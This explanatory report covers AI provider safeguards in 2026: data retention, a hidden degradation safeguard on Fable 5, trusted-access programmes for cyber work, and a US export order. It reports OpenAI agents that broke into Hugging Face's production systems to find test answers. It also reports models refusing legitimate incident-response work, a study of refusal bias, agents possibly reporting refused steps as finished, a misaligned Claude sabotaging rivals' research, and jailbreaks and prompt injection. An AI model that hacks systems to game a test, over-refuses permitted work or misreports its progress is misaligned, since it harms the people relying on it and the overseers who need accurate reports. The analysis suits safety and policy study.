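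Microsoft immediately began limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to a report by The Verge that Babu relayed for Reuters on 10 June. The concern was customer data and confidential information, and Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if its classifiers flag a policy violation. The Free Press Journal noted that Microsoft was offering the same model to its own customers through GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Foundry. These positions are compatible because customers who choose the model can decide what data to send, whereas Microsoft's employees might send data that belongs to someone else.

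Regulated companies had practical objections too. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company that adds a supplier with access to sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Some companies also have strict rules about who may read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, so letting Anthropic staff review them would be a problem even if the reviewers were careful.

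Storing data also creates a risk even if the provider promises not to look at it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that a court in The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention because it had never had their data. The article also reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because storage could expose its private questions.

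Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI previewed its alternative the following week.

### Where the rule stands now

Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default minimum data retention period for all versions of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the 5.2 models released in November. Willing (2026) reported a reversal in September after complaints from businesses, but the headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change.

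As an exception, eligible organisations can now temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention while Anthropic introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it began planning to roll out in phases in autumn 2026. Under that system, the monitoring data can stay in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends alerts to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer's cloud provider charges for the storage.

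The temporary exception covers a customer's "own internal business applications". A bank could therefore qualify for an agent that its employees use, but a company that sells a bookkeeping agent to other firms would need separate terms to offer them zero retention. Anthropic can withdraw the exception, and its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic.

### Confidentiality and the view across customers

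No operator can replace a provider's monitoring. The study company might notice a student asking about nerve agents, but it can't tell whether the same person is trying other companies' products. It also can't recognise when one of its own harmless-looking requests is part of a campaign involving thousands of accounts.

Providers can also learn about their customers' businesses from this traffic. The system prompt and tool descriptions in each request reveal much of how a product works, and the requests also contain whatever data its users supply. Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, but information about a customer's product can be commercially valuable even if no model is trained on it. Even when OpenAI stores no content, it has account and usage data, which could indicate how quickly a customer's product is growing. The Alibaba case shows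 that monitoring can protect a provider's commercial interests as well as the public.

Keeping the data in the customer's cloud reduces these risks, but the provider's software still has to read it. The DeepLearning.AI article distinguishes between a promise that employees can't see the data and a promise that the company's systems can't. Both companies had made only the first, weaker promise when the article appeared, and neither had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper, which helps outsiders examine the design but doesn't replace an independent audit.

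Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen API key or a dishonest employee, but badly when the customer is misusing the model, because the alerts then go to the people responsible. OpenAI's version handles this better in principle, since OpenAI also learns each alert's category and severity and can act on them. But it would have to act without reading the content, which makes it harder to tell an attacker from a security company doing authorised tests.

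Storing traffic for 30 days by default seems reasonable for customers the provider knows little about, since an attacker can open an account under a false name. The case is weaker for a hospital or law firm the provider has already vetted, because the main worry there is stolen credentials and the customer has good reason to act on an alert. Anthropic could strengthen its argument for the default by publishing how many attacks it has caught only because a customer with zero data retention had to turn storage on.

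## Claude Fable 5 and safeguards the user is not told about

An operator finds out when a provider blocks a request or suspends an account, but Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with one safeguard that gave no notice. If a request concerned the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, Fable 5 would still answer, but the safeguard was designed to make the answer worse.

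### From launch to apology

Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the model's 319-page system card. It has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original. The limits applied to work such as building pretraining pipelines (the software behind a new model's first and largest round of training), spreading training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic handled cybersecurity and biology requests openly by passing them to an older model, Opus 4.8. For frontier AI development there would be no switch and no message. Anthropic gave three examples of how it might weaken the answers:

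- Prompt modification changes the text of a request before the model reads it.
- A steering vector is a set of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal activity to push its output in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which the provider can then use for selected requests.

All of this would happen on Anthropic's servers. An agent framework would receive what looked like a normal reply from Fable 5.

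Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The effect could be large for these few customers. If all the affected requests came from 0.1 percent of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would weaken the responses to 30 percent of their requests. AI developers probably send more traffic than the average customer, so the real share may have been lower.

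The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that the model would "secretly degrade its IQ so that the average engineer won't notice", according to Futurism. It also said that Anthropic's filters were already interfering with its work on running models on graphics chips. Nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the hidden safeguard was responsible, because a visible filter or an ordinary bad answer might also explain the interference. Other researchers accused Anthropic of "shadowbanning" them, meaning quietly restricting their accounts.

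On Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic agreed to tell users when the safeguard was applied. It told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 visibly from that week and that the API would return a reason. The company also apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", Willison reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

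### Anthropic's case for a hidden limit

People can see each time a visible safeguard blocks them, so they can keep rewording a request until one version gets through. The provider has to anticipate those rewordings, which takes time and usually means blocking more harmless requests. A hidden safeguard gives no such feedback, so it can target requests more narrowly. Anthropic said this had let it release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives.

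The company's visible safeguards were broad. In the revised *System Card* (2026), Anthropic reported that 20.9 percent of Fable 5's runs on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, triggered a safety refusal and finished on Opus 4.8. The card doesn't break that figure down by category, and cybersecurity probably accounts for much of it. The figure shows how often a visible safeguard can interrupt an agent, but not how often one limited to frontier AI development would have.

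Later evidence suggests that Anthropic could make this safeguard both visible and fairly precise. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* reports that by September, frontier AI development was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. It doesn't give the rates, but the ranking suggests that the choice in June was mostly between launching immediately and taking longer to build a good classifier.

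Counting false positives also understates the harm of a hidden limit. If Anthropic openly sends a harmless request to Opus 4.8, the developer knows which model answered and can try again. With a hidden limit, the developer gets a deliberately weakened answer and believes it is Fable 5's best. Anthropic asks users to report mistaken blocks so that it can narrow its safeguards, but users can't report a limit they don't know was applied. The claim of very few false positives therefore depended on Anthropic's own measurements.

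It is also hard to see why this category needed secrecy when biology didn't. Anthropic told users when a biology safeguard stopped them, even though someone who got past it might obtain help with a weapon.

### A slightly worse step in a long task

Suppose a small company is training a model to read X-rays and asks an agent running on Fable 5 to rewrite the code that spreads the training across 64 machines. A classifier could easily flag the code by mistake because it looks like distributed training infrastructure, even though the company isn't building a rival to Claude.

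Early in the job, the agent chooses how the machines will exchange their results. The weakened model picks a method that works but is slow, and all the later code depends on it. An engineer discussing the design in a chat might have questioned that choice, but an engineer using an agent sees only the finished code, which runs, and has no reason to think that Fable 5 could have done better.

Small losses also add up over a long job. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each independently succeeds 98.9 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds about 80 percent of the time. If each step succeeds 97.5 percent of the time, the job succeeds only about 60 percent of the time. Someone reading individual replies would hardly notice that drop of 1.4 percentage points per step.

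Real agents can recover from some mistakes, for example by running tests. But when a test fails, the agent relies on the same weakened model to diagnose the problem.

The failures can also look like ordinary bugs. Anthropic wrote that early prototypes of the safeguard had caused "repeated reasoning failures" in Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5. It discussed them as a possible welfare problem and reported that the launched version didn't increase the model's apparent distress. That result doesn't show how often the safeguard disrupted operators' work after launch. An operator who ran into such failures would probably blame its own prompts or tools first, and could spend days debugging working software.

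### How many runs it takes to notice

The X-ray company could test for a hidden limit by comparing two sets of runs, one that the limit might affect and one that it shouldn't. The standard formula for comparing two success rates gives the number of runs needed in each set:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 for a significance level of 5 percent, which means that the test reports a difference 5 percent of the time when none exists. The value of *z*₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80 percent, which means that the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 80 to 60 percent:

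*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.2² = 78.4

The company therefore needs 79 runs on each side, or 158 in total. Smaller falls take far more.

| Success rate falls from 80% to | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 60% | 79 |
| 70% | About 290 |
| 75% | About 1,090 |
| 78% | About 6,500 |

These numbers apply only if the company already knows which jobs to compare. If it tracks all its jobs together, the unaffected ones make the measured drop smaller. Suppose the limit cuts success from 80 to 60 percent on one job in ten. The overall rate falls only to 78 percent, which takes about 6,500 runs on each side to detect. If the limit affects one job in a hundred, the overall rate falls to 79.8 percent, which takes about 630,000 runs on each side.

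It could instead sort its jobs into 20 types and test each type separately. At the 5 percent level, about one of the 20 would appear different by chance even if there were no limit. A stricter threshold corrects for this, but each type then needs about 150 runs on each side instead of 79, or about 6,000 runs for all 20 types.

Operators would also find it hard to make a suitable comparison. Fable 5 had the limit from launch, so they had no earlier results without the limit. They could compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, but a weakened Fable 5 might still do as well as the older model. They could also give Fable 5 similar programming tasks unrelated to AI, but those might be easier. Even a clear statistical difference wouldn't show whether a safeguard had caused it.

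Visible switches make this much easier. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8 percent when Fable 5 did the whole task and 17.6 percent when safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, and by the formula above, reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 930 tasks in each group. But the testers could tell the groups apart because the logs recorded every switch, and with a hidden limit they would have had only one combined score.

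The same arithmetic supports part of Anthropic's argument. Someone trying to evade a visible safeguard can tell from one attempt whether a new wording works, but may need dozens of runs to test each wording against a hidden one. However, a large AI lab can afford those runs more easily than the X-ray company can, and would have known to look for the limit because Anthropic had announced it. Secrecy was therefore likely to hinder innocent customers more than it hindered the rivals most capable of building a frontier model.

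### A safety measure and a ban on competitors

Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It also pointed out that its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, a ban that a classifier would enforce against the developers most willing to break it.

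Anthropic also counts the restriction as protection against Claude itself. A misaligned Claude, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could undermine research at another AI company. The ban and the classifiers make it less likely that such companies will use Fable 5 for important research, and Anthropic rates this as a "moderate" mitigating factor. The hidden version of the restriction fitted this argument badly, because it made Claude do worse work on that research without telling the user. Anthropic had chosen and disclosed this limit, but an engineer looking at a bad answer couldn't have told whether the limit or a misaligned Claude was the cause.

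The measures also clearly have a commercial purpose. One heading in the system card calls them "competitive use safeguards", and Anthropic's developer documentation defines the category as help with competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. A rule based only on safety would presumably depend on how careful the customer was, but this one gives a rival with excellent safeguards no more help than a reckless one.

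Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse in a post that Fortune quoted, saying that the lab with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work while everyone else keeps full access. This would test whether a leading lab was willing to slow itself down as well as its competitors. Anthropic's restriction didn't meet that standard, because the company used Mythos 5 extensively in its own work before release. But Howard's rule would stop the frontier from advancing only if each new leader accepted it, and it wouldn't address Anthropic's worry that the next leader might be less careful.

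Anthropic aimed the classifiers narrowly at large-scale training and chip design, which supports the safety explanation, because a company concerned only with sales would also want to block small, cheap models that could take its customers. But Anthropic's richest competitors also do large-scale training and chip design, so the choice of target doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

Openness about a restriction matters more when the provider's motives are mixed. Customers may accept a provider's judgement about bioweapons because they also want to prevent them, but they have much less reason to trust it when a restriction also protects its sales. If the provider refuses openly, customers can at least dispute the decision or take the work elsewhere.

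### The rule in December 2026

The restriction remains, but Anthropic now tells the customer when it applies. On Fable 5.2, a flagged request either goes to Opus 5 or is refused, and Anthropic says fallbacks are always visible.

Anthropic says the classifier for Fable 5 and 5.1 targets a narrow set of tasks, such as work on distributed training infrastructure, the design of AI chips, and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. It acknowledges in its developer documentation that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger the classifier. The X-ray company could still lose Fable 5 partway through its job, perhaps because the agent had read a paper on distributed training, but it would now learn this from one response instead of 158 test runs.

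It might not be able to get the restriction lifted, though, because Anthropic's help page lists no trusted access programme for AI development.

Visible fallback also doesn't guarantee that end users of another company's agent learn that the model has changed, because the operator chooses whether to tell them. An operator that advertises Fable 5 could let Opus 5 finish a job without saying so, and its customers would then be judging Fable 5 by Opus 5's work.

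## Hugging Face's blocked incident response

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with the classifiers it uses in public products switched off. Agents running on those models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. No person directed the attack, which ran from 9 to 13 July and left a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the source five days later.

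Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read the log, but the hosted models it tried first declined much of the work.

### Reading the attacker's log

The investigators had to put the events in order, identify the credentials the intruder had touched, separate real damage from decoys, and list the traces that would help them recognise the intruder elsewhere. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its analysis agents did in hours what would usually take days. The speed was useful because a stolen credential remains dangerous until someone revokes it.

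The agents first sent the log to commercial models over their APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands and code for exploiting software flaws. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic usually passes a cyber request blocked on Fable to an Opus model, but that would have been little help here.

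A partial refusal can make the whole analysis unreliable. Suppose the agents divide 17,000 events into 170 batches of 100, and the provider blocks a fifth of the batches. The timeline will then be missing 3,400 events, probably including the most important ones, because batches with the most dangerous commands are the most likely to trigger a classifier. If the framework doesn't record the refusals, the investigators may not notice the gaps.

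The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. This also avoided sending the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials the log referred to, to another company. The provider of a hosted model would have received both and might have stored them, possibly before Hugging Face had replaced all the credentials.

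The analysis left some uncertainty. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), explained on the website of the security training organisation SANS that the attacking agents had scattered benchmark code that looked just like real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. This was slower than removing only the malicious files, but it didn't depend on the model finding them all.

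### Why the text alone isn't enough

Hugging Face complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". A filter that reads only the request can't reliably tell them apart, because both may send the same text. An investigator might paste in the log and ask which stolen passwords worked, and the attacker could do the same to plan the next step.

Suppose 1,000 people send such logs in a month, and 990 of them are defenders. The provider can block all 1,000 or help all 1,000, including ten attackers. Now suppose an identity check approves 900 defenders and, by mistake, one attacker. The provider can help those 901 people and block the rest. Attackers would then make up about 0.1 percent of the people it helps, compared with 1 percent if it helped everyone, but 90 defenders would still be blocked, perhaps because they never applied.

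Telling the model that the work is authorised doesn't solve the problem. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude it worked for a security company, and anyone can make the same claim. Models may even treat the claim as suspicious. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 percent of them.

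Models refused 30.5 percent of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the others. When students said they were authorised, the refusal rate was 21.8 percent, against 11.6 percent when they didn't. Refusals fell to 13.7 percent when the researchers removed the claim from the same requests, so the claim itself raised the refusal rate. The rest of the difference may be because students mentioned their authorisation mainly in riskier requests.

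The study used models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so its refusal rates are a poor guide to current products. It also found no refusals for log analysis, perhaps because the students' logs contained less attack code than Hugging Face's. But its warning about agents still applies. Developers often state an agent's role in the system prompt, and describing it as an authorised security agent could make refusals more likely. After a refusal, an agent might also skip the step and report that it had finished, whereas a person can reword the question.

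A provider needs information that is harder to fake:

- Identity: who holds the account, checked against a passport or company register.
- Authorisation: whether the owner of the target system has agreed to the work.
- Context: what the account normally does, which tools the agent has, and whether it is examining a past attack or preparing a new one.

None of these is enough alone. A verified employee may be dishonest, and a provider can rarely confirm who owns a server mentioned in a prompt. The framework can help by limiting the agent to systems the operator is allowed to test.

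*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes sorting sensitive knowledge into categories and requiring a stricter identity check for the more dangerous ones. The system would classify the model's output, which could suit incident response well because analyzing a log full of attack code may produce only a harmless list of times and affected machines. Some output would still be dangerous, such as a list of working passwords, which is as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

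### How OpenAI verifies people and projects

The main reply to Hugging Face's complaint is trusted access. OpenAI introduced its trusted access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026, around the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers sent suspicious traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2, and affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity.

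The programme is now called Daybreak Trusted Access and has two tiers. Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Red adds advanced security assessments, such as controlled attacks on systems the customer may test, and is open only to approved organisations. OpenAI describes several steps between an application and a looser safeguard:

1. An individual or an organisation's administrator applies. OpenAI may ask about the applicant's identity, security skills, planned work and the account they will use. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval.
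2. OpenAI approves a particular organisation or workspace. Everything stays off until an administrator turns it on for chosen users or API projects.
3. The user or framework turns it on for the request itself. In OpenAI's Responses API this is a field called access_programs.cyber, and in the Codex app it is a switch that starts in the off position.

The last step lets a company use one account for both ordinary and security work. It also adds another setting that could be misconfigured in the framework. If a subagent omits the field, it may be subject to the standard safeguards even though the company has approval.

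OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses differed by level of access in May. A user asked for code demonstrating a published software flaw, to check a repair. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and suggested safer ways to check for the flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote the code and a vulnerable test server to run it on, but wouldn't help run it against a live website. The specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber also built a tool for running the code against a live website, and tried it on the test server. OpenAI said safeguards would continue to block malicious activity such as stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems.

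Blue approval reduces refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red approval. An incident responder with only Blue approval may therefore have to choose between OpenAI's strongest model and one that is less likely to refuse.

### Why approval doesn't cover an operator's customers

Suppose a security company sells a log-analysis agent to 500 businesses. OpenAI has checked the company and its staff but knows nothing about the people who use the product. If the company's approval also covered those users, an attacker could get past the safeguards by buying a subscription.

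OpenAI therefore forbids approved organisations to use Daybreak in public products, resell it or pass it on to outside users. The security company can turn it on in a separate API project for its own investigations, but must leave it off in the project that serves customers. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for customer-facing work.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that OpenAI may limit zero data retention and access through other companies' platforms for a related reason, which is that it may know less about the user and the purpose of a request in those cases. With a safety identifier, OpenAI could tell that two requests came from the same customer, but not whether that customer was entitled to investigate the server in the log.

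The rule is sensible but hard on small businesses, which are the least likely to have their own security team. They buy a product from someone else, and its maker's approval doesn't extend to them. Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem by controlling what customers receive. It argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that direct access to a model is the riskiest arrangement. A customer who can get only a suggested repair or a security alert has much less opportunity to steer the model towards an attack.

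Anthropic now accepts applications for two such arrangements. In a managed service, the security company's staff use Claude and give customers finished reports. In a constrained product, customers use a tool built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Each service or product needs its own approval. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts, which rules out most conversational agents.

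### Anthropic's programme before and after the incident

Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program in July, but it would have only partly solved Hugging Face's problem. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the program didn't include Fable. Approval also required data retention, so Anthropic would have stored the stolen credentials in the log unless Hugging Face had removed them first.

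The wait for an answer was another problem, since Anthropic aimed to respond to applications within two business days. If Hugging Face had applied on Monday 13 July, when the attack ended, it might have heard back on Wednesday. That is a fast review for a company planning ahead, but the analysis on GLM-5.2 took only hours.

Anthropic always blocked some activities, such as writing ransomware, and blocked others, such as developing tools for security tests, unless a verified defender got permission. Its examples of blocked work did not include reading logs after a break-in, so some of the blocks on Hugging Face were probably mistakes by Anthropic's own standards.

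Anthropic announced a wider programme on 21 August, five weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, but didn't link the change to the incident. The programme has had three tiers since October. Incident response falls under the lowest, Defense Access, which now includes Mythos as well as Opus and Sonnet. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives a target review time of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, the second tier, but says Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. The third tier covers authorised high-risk testing of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

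| | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Anthropic's Defense Access |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals, organisations and governments | Individuals and organisations |
| Newest models with fewer refusals | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but not GPT-6.2 | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
| Zero data retention | Needs a separate arrangement | Only for internal use, with an existing exemption |
| Use for customers | Forbidden; separate partner programme | Separate approval for each service or product |

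Individuals applying to Anthropic for looser safeguards need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Organisations must also attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace API keys at least every seven days. These rules matter because anyone who stole a key from an approved account would also get the looser safeguards.

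OpenAI responded more directly and had added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme by 21 July. This should help with the next investigation, but few victims can expect the company whose models attacked them to offer them access.

The approval process also gives the providers considerable power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in security, and that two AI companies now help decide who gets it. OpenAI wrote in April that it didn't think it appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and that it wanted clear criteria and automated checks. But it still reviews each application. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for rejecting organisations, including the legal environment they operate in and whether they mainly serve military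 or police customers, either of which could exclude a legitimate defender.

### Keeping an open-weight model ready

Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. Lee agrees, writing that "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Even an approved user may be refused by mistake when nobody at the provider is available to correct it.

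Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this advice. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, built the company around open models, and told Fortune that they let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Hugging Face also had the machines and expertise to run such a model. A dental practice without these could rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, but it would then have to send its logs to that company, which might apply its own filters.

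An operator that runs its own model also loses the provider's classifiers and account monitoring. It can install the defences that, according to *From Models to Services*, only a provider can normally build in, but it has to set them up and notice when they fail. Nobody outside the company will see that an employee is using the model to plan an attack, or that an intruder has found it. In Hugging Face's case, the intruder had already moved through several internal clusters, and could have used an unguarded model on the same network to further the attack.

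The log could contain prompt injections hidden in commands or file names. An analysis agent should work on a copy of the log, on a machine with no internet connection and no access to working systems. A successful injection could still make the agent's report wrong, but the agent couldn't delete evidence or send out passwords.

Isolation also eases worries about the model's origin. Sherman (2026) accepts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese model could contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that someone can exploit later. Cutting off the network would stop such a model from sending data out, but the model could still leave an event out of its timeline. Investigators can test it on past incidents they already understand and check important findings by hand. Sherman also notes that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face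 with only the American ones that had refused to help.

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI and crypto czar, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. This is a good argument when the task is reading logs. The same article relays a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8. Attackers could download GLM-5.2 too, so stopping a hosted model of that level from reading logs kept little from them. The argument is much weaker when the task is finding new software flaws, because a stronger hosted model may be able to do things that no open-weight model can. Safeguards on that model at least delay attackers until an open-weight model catches up.

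Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Its advice suits an investigation, in which a few trusted employees examine a fixed set of data and the agent doesn't need to act on anything. It suits a public agent much less, because if the company with 10,000 chemistry students moved its study agent to an open-weight model on its own servers, no model provider would be looking for the one student asking about nerve agents.

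A security team can reasonably use trusted access for work that needs the strongest models and an isolated open-weight model for anything the provider refuses or shouldn't see. It should apply for trusted access and test the open-weight model before it needs them.

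## The US export order that took two Claude models offline

On 12 June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, so every operator using Fable 5 lost it at once, regardless of what they used it for.

### From launch to return

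Anthropic had launched the two models three days earlier, on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply. Anthropic disabled both models that night but kept its older ones, such as Opus 4.8, running.

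Access came back in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to organisations on a government list. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services. Anthropic promised customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry only that it would restore Fable 5 as quickly as possible.

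By then, Anthropic had added the cyber classifier that blocks the technique Amazon's researchers found. It also promised to give the government early access to its strongest models, quickly report serious jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was still unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concern about foreign nationals. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, so the government seems to have dropped the restriction on foreign nationals without Anthropic finding a way to enforce it.

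### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, along with organisations incorporated abroad. A person's location therefore didn't determine whether the order covered them.

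A provider usually knows an operator's name and billing details but much less about the people who use the operator's agent. Suppose the accounting software company is in Ohio, and one of its customers is a Chicago firm whose bookkeeper is a Canadian on a temporary work visa. The provider receives requests from the Ohio company's servers, perhaps with a safety identifier that hides the bookkeeper's name. The software company may have the bookkeeper's email address, but probably only the employer has seen the bookkeeper's passport. If the agent pays invoices on a schedule at night, it isn't clear whose nationality counts.

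Anthropic could in theory have cut off only the operators with foreign users, but few large operators would have kept access. If 5 percent of end users were foreign nationals, spread at random, an operator with 50 users would have about a 92 percent chance of having at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Asking every operator to check its users' passports would have taken far longer than the order allowed, and Anthropic might have faced penalties for an operator's mistake.

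The partial return on 26 June avoided this problem by approving organisations instead of individuals. Foreign employees of a listed organisation could also use Mythos 5. A provider can check its customers against a list of about 100 organisations, but such a short list excludes nearly everyone who would use a general-purpose model.

### What customers lost

Security teams complained the most. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that more than 100 executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. They argued the ban had taken the best models away from the people who find and fix software flaws. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said a ban on foreign nationals would divide security teams whose members come from many countries.

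Operators that had moved an agent to Fable 5 had to switch it over a weekend to an older Claude model or another company's model. They couldn't count on Anthropic's automatic fallback, which works only when a classifier blocks a request. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that software which automatically adopts the newest model was especially exposed. Such software could have made an operator dependent on Fable 5 without the operator choosing it.

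The timing probably limited the damage, because few companies rebuild an important product around a model in its first three days. The same order against Opus 4.8 would have stopped many more agents, including those using it as their backup.

### The jailbreak behind the order

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic included no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced the concern to the Amazon report, in which researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration said it acted because Anthropic hadn't taken Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government based the order on its evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported.

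Anthropic objected that the finding was minor. When it gave the exploit task to other models, all of them produced the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also argued that every provider's safeguards have similar narrow weaknesses, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders can easily check the comparison. If it is right, removing Fable 5 denied attackers almost nothing. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre found both its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

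The government had a better argument for a short pause. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and three days after launch nobody could be certain that the bypass would expose only minor abilities, so a few days of testing would have been a reasonable precaution. But that argument doesn't explain why the order depended on nationality, since an American criminal can use the bypass as easily as a foreign one. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from using the models, including any who could have helped fix the weakness.

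### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence to export something. Kessler said Commerce can send such a letter without approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

US rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this rule probably does not cover Fable 5, because users send and receive text but never get the model's weights. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

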